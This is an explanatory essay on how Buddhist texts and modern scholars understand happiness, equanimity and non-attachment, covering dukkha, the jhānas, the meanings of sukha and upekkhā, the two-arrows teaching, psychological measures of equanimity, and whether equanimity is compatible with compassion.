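# Happiness as equanimity and non-attachment in Buddhist and contemplative thought

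## What problem are these ideals of happiness meant to solve?

Buddhism is a family of religious and philosophical traditions that goes back to the Buddha, who taught in northern India in about the fifth century BCE. Its central concern is *dukkha*, a word in Pali (the language of the oldest complete Buddhist canon) usually translated as "suffering". That translation is too narrow, because dukkha covers not only pain and grief but also the unease hidden in pleasant experiences that will not last. Some translators prefer "stress" or "unsatisfactoriness". The opposite of dukkha is *sukha*, which means happiness, ease or pleasure and ranges from a pleasant sensation to the happiness of *nirvana*, the goal of the Buddhist path. Buddhists prize equanimity (an even, impartial attitude to whatever comes) and non-attachment (relating to things without clinging to them or pushing them away) as answers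 to dukkha. Both ideals are hard to understand without the Buddhist account of what causes dukkha.

The Buddha gave that account in his first sermon, the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, which is available in English from the online library Access to Insight. The account is structured like a medical diagnosis. The complaint is dukkha, which includes birth, ageing, sickness, death, being with what one loathes, being separated from what one loves, and "not to get what one wants". The cause is craving. The cure is to let go of craving completely, and the treatment is the eightfold path, a training in outlook, conduct and meditation. The Buddha opens the sermon by rejecting two other treatments, self-torment and indulgence in sensual pleasure.

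### From feeling tone to clinging

*Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics* (Harris, 2014) uses the example of an apple to explain how craving arises. An eye, an apple and visual awareness come together, which Buddhists call contact. Contact brings a feeling tone (*vedanā*), the pleasant, unpleasant or neutral quality of the experience before any reaction to it. A pleasant tone prompts craving (*taṇhā*), a compulsive wanting of the apple, and craving develops into clinging (*upādāna*), in which the person goes after it. If somebody else takes the apple, the person feels envy or resentment. An unpleasant tone can start the same process, except that the person craves for the thing to go away.

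The difference between craving and clinging is subtle. In the *Visuddhimagga*, a fifth-century manual translated by Ñāṇamoli (1956), the scholar Buddhaghosa describes clinging to pleasures as craving that has become firm. He also reports a comparison from other teachers, in which craving is a thief reaching out his hand in the dark and clinging is the hand closing on the goods. Besides clinging to pleasures, the Buddha lists clinging to views, to habits and practices, and to doctrines of a self in *An Analysis of Dependent Co-arising*, a discourse from the Pali canon.

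The Buddha argues for each link by asking whether the effect could occur without its cause. In *The Mahanidana Sutta* (Buddhist Publication Society, 1984), he asks his attendant Ananda whether there would be any craving if there were no feeling of any kind anywhere, and Ananda answers that there certainly would not. This shows that craving needs feeling, but not that feeling always leads to craving. The remedy depends on it being possible to feel without craving, because if every pleasant feeling led to craving, the only way to stop craving would be to stop feeling.

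According to Harris, enjoyment leads to craving through ignorance, the habit of treating passing, dependent things as if they were lasting, independent and able to satisfy. An awakened person sees, tastes and enjoys an apple without expecting it to keep satisfying anyone, so no craving follows. Everyone else wants permanence from objects that cannot supply it. Their clinging produces dukkha because the wanting remains after the apple is eaten or the beauty fades.

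Craving also harms other people. In the conversation with Ananda, the Buddha describes a second sequence that begins with craving. It leads through pursuit and gain to attachment, possessiveness, stinginess and the guarding of property, and then to "the taking up of clubs and weapons", quarrels and slander.

The full sequence in *An Analysis of Dependent Co-arising* has twelve links. It starts with ignorance, later reaches feeling and clinging, and ends with rebirth, ageing and death. The Buddha also describes the reverse, in which the end of ignorance ends every later link, including feeling. If this happened within a single life, it would contradict the claim that awakened people still enjoy apples. Traditional commentators avoid the contradiction by spreading the links over several lives, so that feeling stops only when rebirth does.

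A reader who doubts rebirth can still accept the account of how contact leads to clinging, which is a claim about ordinary psychology. However, in *The Good, The Beautiful, and The True*, the American monk and translator Bhikkhu Bodhi (2001) warns that removing rebirth leaves an "eviscerated version of the teaching". Even so, he starts his own account of happiness from what people can observe in this life.

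### Three kinds of dukkha

In a short dialogue in dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's chief disciples, divides dukkha into three kinds.

Plain pain, such as the pain of a stubbed toe, is the easiest kind of suffering to recognise. Harris also includes frustration, embarrassment and grief. Awakening does not remove all plain pain, since the scriptures describe the Buddha falling ill and suffering from a splinter in his foot. Buddhist sources disagree about whether an awakened person can also feel mental pain.

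The suffering of change occurs in pleasant experiences, as when the pleasure of a good holiday turns into gloom on the last evening because the holiday is over. Harris finds two different complaints about pleasure here. One is about the world. Pleasures would be fine if they lasted, but people have to struggle for them, guard them and then lose them. Bhaddiya, a king who became a monk, used to repeat "what bliss, what bliss" while he meditated. The other monks assumed he was missing his palace. He explained that as a king he had lived in constant fear of losing his wealth, even with guards all around him, and that only now was his mind at ease.

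The other, much more radical complaint is about the person who craves. The Buddha compares someone pursuing sensual pleasure to a leper who scratches his sores and burns them over hot coals, which gives some satisfaction but makes the sores worse. On this view, even a pleasure that never ended would fail to satisfy, because craving grows as people indulge it. Harris goes further and finds in the texts the claim that every moment of craved pleasure contains a subtle dissatisfaction, which the person enjoying it may not notice. This is the hardest part of the diagnosis to assess. Most people know what it is like to lose a pleasure, but someone who reports having a lovely time may reasonably ask for evidence that they are suffering without knowing it.

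The suffering of conditioned existence applies to every experience that depends on causes, including neutral ones. Harris compares it to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire its staff. The job is unsatisfactory even on days when nothing bad happens. Any experience may give way to pain at any time because nobody fully controls its causes. This brings a general anxiety about one's situation, whereas the suffering of change brings fear of losing a particular thing.

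How far a change of attitude can cure conditioned suffering depends on how it is defined. Harris limits it to minds under the sway of ignorance and craving, so an awakened person is free of it. In a note to Sāriputta's dialogue, the translator cites Buddhaghosa's manual, which defines it more widely to include all conditioned phenomena, because they arise and pass away. An awakened person's experiences also arise and pass away, so on this definition some dukkha seems to remain until death, however wisely a person lives.

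### Not-self, nirvana and meditation

Ignorance involves a mistake about the owner of an experience as well as about its object. According to the doctrine of not-self, no permanent, independent self exists to be protected or satisfied. "Self" is a convenient name for a stream of bodily and mental events, much as "forest" is for a group of trees. In the dialogue with Ananda, the Buddha argues that a person who identified a pleasant feeling as the self would have to conclude, when it stopped, "My self has disappeared." This argument counts only against identifying the self with feeling, and Buddhists need others to rule out selves of different kinds. The doctrine's practical implication is that possession can't make anyone permanently secure, because there is no lasting owner.

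Nirvana is the end of craving, hatred and delusion. In the traditional teaching, it also brings release from the round of rebirth. Meditation is a large part of the path to nirvana, and two of the path's eight parts, right mindfulness and right concentration, concern it directly. Mindfulness lets a practitioner notice a feeling tone as it comes and goes, before craving takes hold. Concentration steadies and calms the mind. Other exercises cultivate attitudes such as kindness, which the meditator directs first toward herself, then toward a friend, a stranger and finally an enemy.

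Three branches of Buddhism supply most of the texts and many of the meditators relevant to these ideals. Theravada, the main tradition of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, relies on the Pali canon. Mahayana developed in India and spread through East Asia. Its ideal is the *bodhisattva*, who seeks awakening for the sake of all beings. Tibetan Buddhism is a form of Mahayana with its own canon and meditative practices. The three disagree about a good deal, but they share the diagnosis. A discourse in the Tibetan canon, 84000's *Teaching the Fundamental Exposition and Detailed Analysis of Dependent Arising*, lists the same twelve links from ignorance to death.

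### One lost promotion and three theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, it has become standard to sort theories of well-being into three groups, a division that goes back to Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests they care about more than how things feel.

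Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. A would-be novelist on the experience machine only seems to write a novel, so the want goes unmet. But simple versions of the theory have trouble with a case of Parfit's. Suppose a free, harmless drug gave no pleasure and left its user with a strong desire for more every morning, which the user could always satisfy. Taking it would produce a lifetime of satisfied wants, but it is hard to see how the user would benefit. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to wants about the shape of one's whole life, or count only the wants a person would keep if fully informed.

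On an objective list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are common examples. Critics find the theory elitist because it implies that people's lives lack something they may not care about.

Suppose Ruth has worked for three years towards a promotion, and the post goes to a colleague. A hedonist counts her disappointment and the enjoyment the job would have brought, less the worry and the late nights. If the job would have made her miserable, she is better off without it. A desire theorist thinks her life is going worse in one respect, even before she hears the news, because she did not get what she wanted. An informed-desire theorist may disregard the loss if she would not have wanted the job after a week of seeing what it involved. A list theorist would not judge by her disappointment alone, but would also ask what the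 post would have added in achievement or knowledge and how much time with friends it would have taken away.

The Buddha's answer begins with Ruth's reaction. In another discourse on Access to Insight, he names eight "worldly conditions": gain and loss, status and disgrace, praise and censure, pleasure and pain. Everyone meets them, but an untrained person welcomes the gain and rebels against the loss, and the mind "remains consumed" with it. A trained person does not rebel, reflecting that the loss is "inconstant, stressful, & subject to change".

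Even with training, Ruth's colleague would still have the job and the higher salary, and the news may still sting, since an unpleasant feeling tone is not yet craving. The training removes the craving that comes next, when Ruth demands that it should not have happened and spends hours thinking about what she deserved.

Getting what one wants, such as the promotion, still leaves a person open to suffering. In *The Great Mass of Stress*, the Buddha describes a man who works hard, earns nothing and beats his breast over his wasted effort. He then describes a man who grows rich but is vulnerable to kings, thieves, fire, flood and "hateful heirs". He recommends that both escape by subduing their desire.

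This argument works better for some wants than for others. In a passage collected in *The First Noble Truth*, the canon's examples of "not getting what is wanted" are wishes not to age, fall ill or die, which nobody can fulfil by wishing. But people do get promotions, and some are pleased with them for years. To cover Ruth's case, the argument also needs the premise that craving is insatiable, so that she would soon be fretting about the next promotion. Bodhi asserts this and points to the sedatives and sleeping tablets in rich people's bathroom cabinets. That is an anecdote, and how often success brings lasting contentment is an empirical question.

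Ruth could take the Buddha's advice under any of the three theories. A hedonist could recommend it because rebelling against a loss hurts. A desire theorist could say that she has a deeper desire to be free of this sort of distress, and a list theorist could put freedom from craving on the list. The Buddha's advice is primarily a claim about the causes of distress and its cure, and scholars disagree about which theory of well-being, if any, lies behind it. Bodhi himself points out a limit to this cure, which is that people weighed down by hunger, disease and poverty "cannot easily find happiness" and need some material security first. If Ruth needed the raise to pay her rent, changing her desires would solve only part of her problem.

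## What do Buddhist texts count as happiness?

The Buddha treated money as relevant to the happiness of lay people. In *Debtlessness*, a short discourse from the Pali canon, he describes four kinds of bliss (*sukha*) to Anāthapiṇḍika, a householder. The bliss of having comes from wealth that a person has earned honestly by hard work. The bliss of partaking comes from using that wealth and doing good with it. The bliss of debtlessness comes from owing nothing to anyone, and the bliss of blamelessness comes from doing no wrong in deed, word or thought.

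In each case the householder feels joy when he thinks about a fact of his life, such as owing nothing. None of the four is a bodily sensation. If Ruth had won her promotion, her satisfaction at having earned the bigger salary would have been the bliss of having. In the discourse's closing verse, the three that concern money are not worth "one sixteenth" of the bliss of blamelessness.

The Buddha is telling a rich man that a clear conscience about everything he does will make him happier than his money will. In *The Buddhist Concept of Happiness* (Buddhist Publication Society), the monk Henepola Gunaratana interprets blamelessness more narrowly, as the thought that one has earned one's wealth honestly. That can't be all it means, because honest earning is already part of the bliss of having.

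Householders can have all four. The canon describes other kinds of happiness for people who leave home, and ranks them higher. In a set of brief passages on dhamma.gift, the Buddha compares kinds of happiness in pairs. He prefers the happiness of renunciation to sensual happiness, and the happiness of no attachments to the happiness of attachments. Modern Theravada writers still make such lists. *Buddhadhamma*, a long treatise on doctrine, has entries for coarse pleasure, refined happiness, and the happiness of solitude, insight and awakening, among many others. According to Anālayo's *From Craving to Liberation*, all these classifications reflect the ideas that only some happiness is wholesome and that wholesome happiness develops in stages.

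The happiness of renunciation begins with relief. In a passage Gunaratana quotes, the Buddha describes a monk who settles down to meditate and finds that greed, ill will, drowsiness, restlessness and doubt have left him. The Buddha compares him to a man who has paid off a debt, recovered from an illness, left prison, escaped slavery or crossed a desert safely. The monk feels gladness, then rapture, then his body grows calm, and then he feels happiness (sukha), which lets his mind concentrate. Happiness is therefore partly a means to concentration, since a contented mind settles more easily than a miserable one.

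### The four absorptions

A *jhāna* is a state of deep, steady concentration in which the meditator has withdrawn from sense pleasures. The canon describes four *jhānas* in set phrases, which appear in *Many Things to Be Felt*, a translation of the Bahuvedanīya Sutta. The meditator drops something at each step.

| Jhāna | Directed thought | Rapture (*pīti*) | Pleasure (*sukha*) | Equanimity (*upekkhā*) |
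|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Present | Present, "born of seclusion" | Present, "born of seclusion" | Not mentioned |
| Second | Gone | Present, "born of concentration" | Present, "born of concentration" | Not mentioned |
| Third | Gone | Gone | Present, sensed "with the body" | Present |
| Fourth | Gone | Gone | Gone, and pain with it | Present and pure |

Sukha has a narrow meaning in this table. It is a pleasant feeling, one ingredient of the absorptions among others.

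Buddhaghosa distinguishes rapture, which is gladness about something good, from pleasure, which is the enjoyment of it. He gives the example of a traveller exhausted in a desert, who feels rapture when he hears of a pond at the edge of a wood and pleasure when he reaches the shade and drinks.

Buddhist schools disagree about whether rapture is a feeling. Theravada thinkers class it among the mind's other activities, and many scholars have described it as intense or agitating. Font, in *Is joy (pīti) a feeling (vedanā)*, argues that they read a later theory back into the discourses, where rapture is simply a feeling and roughly a synonym for mental happiness. A meditator who enters the third jhāna gives up rapture but keeps a pleasant feeling. If Font is right, the rapture given up is also a pleasant feeling, rather than a response to something pleasant, as the Theravada view holds.

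By either account the third jhāna is still very pleasant. The Buddhist Publication Society's *Nibbāna As Living Experience* retells the canon's comparison of this state to a lotus growing entirely under water. Pleasure reaches every part of the meditator's body as cool water reaches every part of the lotus. In the fourth jhāna that pleasure also fades, leaving mindfulness and equanimity. Equanimity here means a balanced state of mind, though the Pali word has other uses. The canon nevertheless ranks the fourth jhāna as a higher happiness than the third.

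### Ten pleasures, the last without feeling

The Bahuvedanīya Sutta starts with a quarrel about how many feeling tones there are. Udāyin, a monk, says there are three: pleasant, painful and neutral. Pañcakaṅga, a carpenter named after the five tools he carried, according to Tan (2009) in *Bahuvedanīya Sutta*, says there are only two, because the Buddha has described neutral feeling as a peaceful and sublime pleasure. Neither persuades the other. When the Buddha hears about it, he says that both are right, because he has taught two feelings, three, five and as many as 108, depending on how he was explaining them.

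The Buddha then ranks ten pleasures. Sense pleasure is the lowest, followed by the four jhānas. Next come four "formless" attainments, in which the meditator is aware of infinite space, then of infinite consciousness, then of nothingness, and then of something so faint that it is neither perception nor non-perception. The highest is the cessation of perception and feeling, which *(Navaka) Nibbāna Sutta* (Tan, 2008) describes as a sort of suspended animation that can last up to a week. At every step before the last, the Buddha mentions people who think they have found the highest pleasure, and replies, "I do not grant them that."

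Only the lowest four of the ten include a pleasant feeling. The fifth, the fourth jhāna, is "neither pleasure nor pain", and the pleasant feeling does not return in the higher states. It makes sense to read the Buddha as ranking these states by how little in them could disturb anyone, since he can't be ranking them by how pleasant they feel.

According to a note in *Many Things to Be Felt*, the carpenter was at least partly right, since the Buddha counts the neutral feeling of the fourth jhāna as a pleasure. He would be wrong about neutral feeling in general, though, because a person waiting for a bus may feel neither pleasure nor pain without that feeling being sublime.

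The Buddha expects rival teachers to object to the last item by asking how he can describe the end of all feeling as a pleasure. He tells Ananda to answer that pleasant feeling is not the only thing he counts as pleasure: "Wherever pleasure is found, in whatever terms," he describes it as pleasure. This answer makes sukha a wider category than pleasant feeling, but leaves unexplained what a state without feeling has in common with pleasant feeling.

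The traditional Pali commentary, quoted in the translator's notes to the discourse in *Majjhima Nikaya*, divides pleasure into two kinds. Felt pleasure covers sense pleasure and the eight attainments from the first jhāna up to neither perception nor non-perception, while cessation is unfelt pleasure. Both are pleasure "in the sense of their being painfree states". Freedom from pain is not much for the two to have in common, since a patient under general anaesthetic has it too and few people would call her happy.

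### Sāriputta's argument

In *Unbinding*, a discourse named after the translator's word for nirvana, Sāriputta tells a group of monks that nirvana is pleasant. One of them asks how there can be pleasure where nothing is felt. Sāriputta answers, "Just that is the pleasure here, my friend," meaning that the absence of feeling is itself the pleasure.

Sāriputta argues from what happens when a meditator's concentration slips. If thoughts of sense pleasure come back to a monk in the first jhāna, they afflict him as pain would afflict a healthy person, and the Buddha has said that whatever is an affliction is dukkha. So the things most people pursue as pleasures are a kind of suffering to someone who has found something better. In the second jhāna, the affliction is directed thought. In the third it is rapture, which the monk was enjoying one stage earlier. The pattern continues through the formless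 attainments until cessation, where nothing is left to afflict anyone. Sāriputta says his listeners can understand from this how nirvana is pleasant, extrapolating from states they may know to one they don't. In Tan's translation, they can understand it "indirectly", a word the commentary explains as "by reasoning".

The fourth jhāna is the one exception to this pattern. In the main editions of the Pali text, equanimity afflicts the monk there, even though it is supposed to be the stage's best quality. A note in *Unbinding* suggests that the monk spoils the stillness by noticing his own equanimity. Tan prefers a variant reading in which the affliction is joy connected with equanimity, which would fit the rest of the series because joy belongs to the stage below.

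The argument has two weak points. Sāriputta shows that thoughts of sense pleasure are unwelcome to a monk in the first jhāna, but it doesn't follow that they are unpleasant for everyone else. A phone call can be unwelcome during a concert and still please someone at home who is hoping for one. To extend the argument to people who have never meditated, he also needs the disputed claim that ordinary pleasure contains a dissatisfaction they haven't noticed.

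The other problem concerns cessation, the highest stage. At every lower stage, the meditator can enjoy the relief of having dropped something, but in cessation nobody is enjoying anything. Happiness may increase as the meditator drops one thing after another, but it does not follow that happiness is greatest when everything has been dropped.

A modern version of the argument runs into a similar difficulty. In *Better to Be a Renunciant*, Fink (2013) compares satisfying a desire to recovering from an illness. Recovery is good, but it is better never to have been ill. Fink admits, however, that eating gives a pleasure beyond the relief of hunger. If so, a state with neither hunger nor food lacks a pleasure that a good dinner provides. A Buddhist can reply that the dinner isn't worth the hunger, worry and work that come with it. That may be true, but it is a judgement about what is worth having,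 and using the word sukha for both the pleasure of eating and the state without hunger doesn't settle it.

### Has the word changed its meaning?

Up to the third jhāna, sukha is something a person feels, but in cessation it is the absence of feeling. How obvious this change is in English depends on the translator's choice of word. "This unbinding is pleasant" sounds like a contradiction when nobody feels anything. "Happiness, friends, is this nibbāna", in dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, is easier to accept because English speakers often call a life or a marriage happy without meaning any particular sensation.

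Sāriputta also uses sukha to mean the absence of certain troubles in *Pathama Sukha Sutta*, translated by Nizamis. When a wanderer asks him what is pleasant and what is painful, he answers, "Rebirth, friend, is painful; non-rebirth is pleasant." He explains that anyone who is reborn can expect cold and heat, hunger and thirst. Etymologists disagree about the origin of sukha, which wouldn't prove what Sāriputta meant by the word. Tan traces it to roots meaning "easy" and "to endure", which would suit cessation well, as there is nothing in it to endure. Another proposal involves a chariot with a good axle-hole.

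The most natural reading is that sukha has a narrow sense, pleasant feeling, and a broad one, freedom from dukkha. The monk asks his question in the narrow sense and Sāriputta answers in the broad one. On this reading Sāriputta doesn't contradict himself, but his claim is much less surprising, because "nirvana is happiness" then means little more than that nirvana is the end of dukkha, which every monk in the audience already believed.

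Awakened people are not always in cessation, however, and they also have a happiness that they feel. Tan quotes a discourse in which an awakened monk looks back over his mind, sees that it is free of greed, hatred and delusion, and feels joy. The Buddha ranks this joy above the joy of the jhānas. Tan thinks Sāriputta was feeling it when he made his announcement. Someone who finds unfelt happiness baffling could still see why a person would want this joy.

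### Sukha as flourishing

Gunaratana also divides happiness into felt and unfelt, but for him unfelt happiness comes from removing every defilement from the mind and never changes afterwards. The commentary used the term for cessation, a temporary state that a meditator enters and leaves.

The definition that psychologists know best comes from *Buddhist and Psychological Perspectives on Emotions and Well-Being* (2005), which the psychologists Ekman and Davidson wrote with two Buddhists, Matthieu Ricard and B. Alan Wallace, after a meeting with the Dalai Lama. They define sukha as "a state of flourishing" that arises from mental balance and insight into reality. They also call it "a trait and not a state", so the "state" in the definition presumably means a lasting condition. A person with this trait has a deep sense of well-being, tends towards compassion and is less vulnerable to circumstances.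 Winning the lottery brings a burst of pleasure but doesn't change the trait. Changing it requires training, which Buddhists think takes decades.

Ricard, a monk in the Tibetan tradition, separates pleasure from happiness more sharply. In *The Dalai Lama* (Ricard, 2011), he writes that Buddhists see "no direct relationship between pleasure and happiness". Pleasure depends on time and place and fades with repetition; even beautiful music would become unbearable after several days. It can also accompany cruelty. Ricard does not object to enjoying a swim in the sea or the scent of a rose, as long as this does not lead to craving. But he describes happiness as a way of being that "underlies and suffuses all emotional states", including sadness. His example is the Dalai Lama, who in 2008 felt deep sorrow and powerlessness over the killing of Tibetan protesters but said that he could still find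 inner peace. *A Buddhist View of Happiness* (2014) repeats this account and puts the most emphasis on removing ignorance.

Ricard is right that the old texts separate better happiness from worse, but they use one noun, sukha, for all of it and mark the differences with adjectives and rankings. The modern definition excludes most of what the canon calls sukha, including the pleasure of a good meal, a householder's relief at owing nothing, and even the pleasure of the third jhāna, which ends when the meditation does. The claim that pleasure has "no direct relationship" to happiness is also too strong for the Bahuvedanīya Sutta, which ranks sense pleasure as the lowest kind of sukha.

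The definition by Ekman and colleagues also excludes the top of the ladder, a state without perception, because they hold that sukha involves an unfiltered awareness of reality, and nobody can be aware of anything without perception. Nor does it mention release from rebirth, which Sāriputta offered as his plainest example of what is pleasant. It does include much else, such as compassion and a sense of connection with other beings. Compassion is not a new idea, and Gunaratana quotes a canonical discourse on loving-kindness, but he treats kindness as a source of happiness, while Ekman and colleagues make compassion part of what happiness is.

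Some of these differences come from tradition. Ekman and colleagues say they are presenting Indo-Tibetan Buddhism, and they offer a definition suited to that context. Happiness in their sense is also much easier for psychologists to study than cessation, and there is now a questionnaire based on Ricard's account. But a high score on it would not show whether someone had reached even the first jhāna. The two ideas differ most clearly on sadness. A meditator has to leave distress behind to enter the fourth jhāna, whereas the Dalai Lama says he weeps during his morning meditation as he thinks of the suffering of others, and Ricard counts him as happy.

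## What is equanimity, and how does it differ from indifference?

If the Dalai Lama can weep during his morning meditation and still be at peace, peace can't mean feeling nothing. Buddhists would credit his equanimity, but the Pali word for it, *upekkhā*, has several meanings, not all of which describe a virtue. *Relating Equanimity to Mindfulness* (Anālayo, 2021) distinguishes neutral feeling, impartiality towards other beings, and mental balance.

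Upekkhā in the sense of a neutral feeling, like that of the person waiting for a bus, is not an achievement. A landlord who feels neutral as he evicts a family has it too, but that doesn't make him admirable. In one discourse the Buddha recommends it only when wholesome states of mind grow along with it, and warns against it when unwholesome ones do. In a Chinese version of the discourse, the test is whether it harms anyone.

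Equanimity is the last of four attitudes that Buddhists call the immeasurables, because there is no limit to the beings they can cover. The others are loving-kindness, compassion and sympathetic joy, which is pleasure in other people's good fortune. A meditator who practises equanimity regards friends, strangers and enemies impartially, but care for them comes mostly from the other three attitudes. According to the website vipassana.info, someone developing equanimity does not think about making others happy or relieving their misery. Buddhaghosa, in the online edition at tipitaka.theravada.su, writes that the meditator sets aside even the thought "May they be free from enmity".

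Impartiality without the other three would therefore give a person no reason to help anybody, and the Buddha objected when he saw an example. A monk kept contradicting Sāriputta in public while Ananda did nothing. The Buddha first made clear that Sāriputta was right. Then he asked Ananda how he could look on with equanimity while someone harassed a senior monk, and whether he had no compassion. Anālayo concludes that a practitioner has to notice when a situation calls for compassion rather than equanimity.

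The sense of equanimity that matters most for happiness is mental balance. A balanced person does not grasp at what she likes or recoil from what she dislikes. This can't be the same as neutral feeling, because the third jhāna contains both equanimity and a good deal of pleasure. The Buddha is said to have stayed balanced whether all, some, or none of his students were listening to him. Anālayo describes an exercise for developing this quality, in which the meditator looks for something repulsive in what attracts her and something attractive in what repels her. Once she can see a thing either way, she depends less on her first judgment. But more equanimity is not always better. The Buddha recommends it when the mind is agitated, but advises developing energy and joy when the mind is sluggish.

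Buddhaghosa lists ten kinds of upekkhā. He argues, in a passage on tipitaka.theravada.su, that six of them are really one quality in different settings, just as one man may be a boy, a general or a king at different times. The six include both the impartiality of the immeasurables and the equanimity of the jhānas. *The Basic Factors*, a modern analysis of concentration, finds only two basic senses of the word in the canon, neutral feeling and an even mind. Anālayo distinguishes impartiality from balance because meditators develop them through different practices. In everyday life a person can have one without the other, for example by bearing her own toothache calmly while still strongly favouring her friends.

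### The near enemy

Buddhaghosa gives each of the four immeasurables a far enemy, its opposite, and a near enemy, which people can easily mistake for it. The far enemies of equanimity are greed and resentment. Its near enemy is the "equanimity of unknowing", in the translation on tipitaka.theravada.su.

Modern teachers usually call the near enemy of equanimity indifference, but Buddhaghosa describes it more precisely. He has in mind a foolish, untaught person who stays calm when he looks at something because he hasn't understood what is good or dangerous about it. Buddhaghosa says this resembles real equanimity because both involve ignoring faults and virtues. Presumably, though, the equanimous person has seen them and isn't swayed by them.

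Suppose two doctors report the same bad scan in the same level voice. One understands what the result will mean for the patient, and the other hasn't thought about it. A listener might not be able to tell them apart until the patient asked questions.

Traditional scholars in Myanmar translated upekkhā as "indifference", but they did not mean negligence, according to Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Perfection of Equanimity*. A person with upekkhā pays attention to both sad and happy things, but in a balanced way.

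Attention and understanding are not enough, because a cruel person may understand someone's pain and not care. In *The Four Sublime States*, the German-born monk Nyanaponika therefore treats the four immeasurables as a set. Compassion keeps equanimity from becoming "cold indifference", and equanimity gives compassionate people the patience and courage to continue when they face great suffering.

Nyanaponika also thinks that equanimity lasts only if it comes from insight, and he names two insights that produce it. One concerns *kamma*, the doctrine that people inherit the results of their own deeds, including deeds in earlier lives. He argues that if everything that happens to me is the result of what I have done, there is no hostile outside world to fear. This may help someone to be patient about her own troubles, but if she applies it to a sick child, she may think the child brought the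 illness on himself, which is very close to the coldness Nyanaponika wants to avoid.

The other insight is not-self, which is easier to try without believing in rebirth. When a project fails and a person thinks "my work has failed", Nyanaponika attributes the disturbance to the word "my". He recommends gradually giving up thoughts of "mine", starting with small things.

### The two arrows

In Access to Insight's *Sallatha Sutta*, the Buddha tells his monks that trained and untrained people all feel pleasure, pain and neutral feelings. But an untrained person in pain grieves, laments and beats his breast. He feels two pains, one bodily and one mental, as if someone had shot him with one arrow and then immediately with another. A trained disciple feels only the bodily pain.

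The second arrow also leads to further trouble. The untrained person resists the pain and, knowing no other escape from it, turns to sensual pleasure and becomes obsessed with that as well. Eating a tub of ice cream after a horrible day at work is a familiar example. The trained disciple knows another way out of pain, so he doesn't turn to pleasure for relief.

On this account, a person with equanimity still feels the pain of a toothache but isn't distressed by it. Experiments on meditators could test whether long practice has this effect.

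The arrow comparison is harder to apply to disappointment and grief. When Ruth hears that her colleague has got the promotion, nothing has happened to her body. If the first arrow is always bodily, all her pain is the second arrow, and equanimity would remove all of it. It seems more sensible to separate an unpleasant feeling, which may be mental, from the craving that follows it. The Dalai Lama's sorrow over the Tibetan protesters was also mental, so it counts as a first arrow only if the first arrow can include mental feelings.

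Even on a generous reading of the arrows, the closing verse is hard to reconcile with the joy that awakened monks are supposed to feel. In the verse, a learned person senses neither pleasure nor pain, and the translator adds that this means mental feelings.

### Two psychological definitions

Psychologists who study meditation have mostly focused on mental balance. Desbordes, Gard, Hoge and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Mindfulness*, define equanimity as an even-minded state or disposition towards all experiences, whatever their source and whether they are pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. A person can be equanimous and still have emotions. In a passage that Anālayo quotes, the researchers expect equanimity to show mainly in the timing of an emotion, because an equanimous person lets go of her first response sooner and returns to her usual state faster.

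The other influential definition of equanimity is the "decoupling" of desire from feeling tone, so that whether something is pleasant no longer determines whether a person wants it. Juneau (2020), in *Reliability and validity of an equanimity questionnaire*, credits this definition to Hadash and colleagues (2016). *New Research From Clinical Psychological Science*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, adds that values and long-term goals may determine what a person wants instead.

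Suppose Tom has a toothache at his mother's birthday dinner and is served a chocolate tart. If he is even-minded, the tart tastes good and the tooth hurts, but neither agitates him for long. He doesn't spend the main course thinking about the tart, or the rest of the evening dreading the dentist.

If Tom's wanting is decoupled from pleasure and pain, he may enjoy the tart just as much, but he decides whether to eat it for other reasons. He might have a slice because his mother baked it, or refuse because he is diabetic. He wants to see a dentist because his aching tooth may be infected, and he would still want to go if the pain stopped overnight.

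Tom could meet one definition of equanimity without meeting the other. If he trembled in the dentist's chair but stayed because he valued his health, his wanting would be decoupled from his feelings, but he would not be even-minded. If he calmly ate every dessert on the table because each looked nice, he would be even-minded, but his wanting would still follow his feelings. Juneau treats the two as separate parts of equanimity and measures each.

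Neither definition fully excludes indifference, the near enemy of equanimity. Someone who is too dull or exhausted to react to anything may be even-minded. A severely depressed person may have no desire for things she would find pleasant, so her desires are decoupled from feeling tone, but a Buddhist would not call this equanimity. The reference to values and goals is therefore important, because decoupling is good only if something better than pleasure guides desire instead.

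*Examining the Decoupling Model of Equanimity in Mindfulness Training* (Shoham, Hadash and Bernstein, 2018) later gave the model some support. The researchers taught mindfulness to 82 beginners over three weeks and collected 52 reports on their experience during daily life and meditation. When people were more mindful, they were more willing to have their experiences and less inclined to avoid unpleasant ones. The model also covers pleasant experiences, for which these findings are weaker evidence.

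### Could an equanimous person be compassionate?

A person who is even-minded about everything would seem to be even-minded about other people's suffering, which makes it hard to see how she could be compassionate. Panaïoti (2014), in *Are Freedom from Suffering and Boundless Compassion Contradictory Ideals*, discusses a closely related problem in Buddhist texts, which describe awakened people as both free from suffering and boundlessly compassionate. Compassion ordinarily involves distress at another's pain, and the word comes from the Latin for "suffering with". According to the texts, infinitely many beings are in pain at any time, so anyone with boundless compassion should be suffering boundlessly.

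One solution is to deny that awakened compassion hurts, and some Theravada sources support this. A commentator defines compassion as the desire to remove suffering, which a person could have without being upset. When the spirit Sakka tells the Buddha that a liberated man shouldn't instruct others, the Buddha replies that such a man can do so out of concern without becoming attached. Buddhaghosa warns meditators not to confuse compassion with sadness. Nyanaponika agrees that a wise person's heart stays serene, and asks how such a person could otherwise help anyone.

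However, Panaïoti notes that Buddhaghosa also tells meditators to start with compassion for their loved ones and then extend it to strangers and enemies. This makes the compassion he teaches sound like ordinary compassion, which hurts, extended to more people.

Panaïoti prefers a solution he finds in Buddhists who wrote in Sanskrit, most of whom openly say that compassion involves suffering, even for a Buddha. He proposes that nirvana ends the frustration, insecurity and fear of loss that come from craving, but not the suffering that comes from compassion. Compassionate suffering is only ever about other people's pain. It comes from being open to them, whereas the suffering of craving comes from trying to protect a fragile self.

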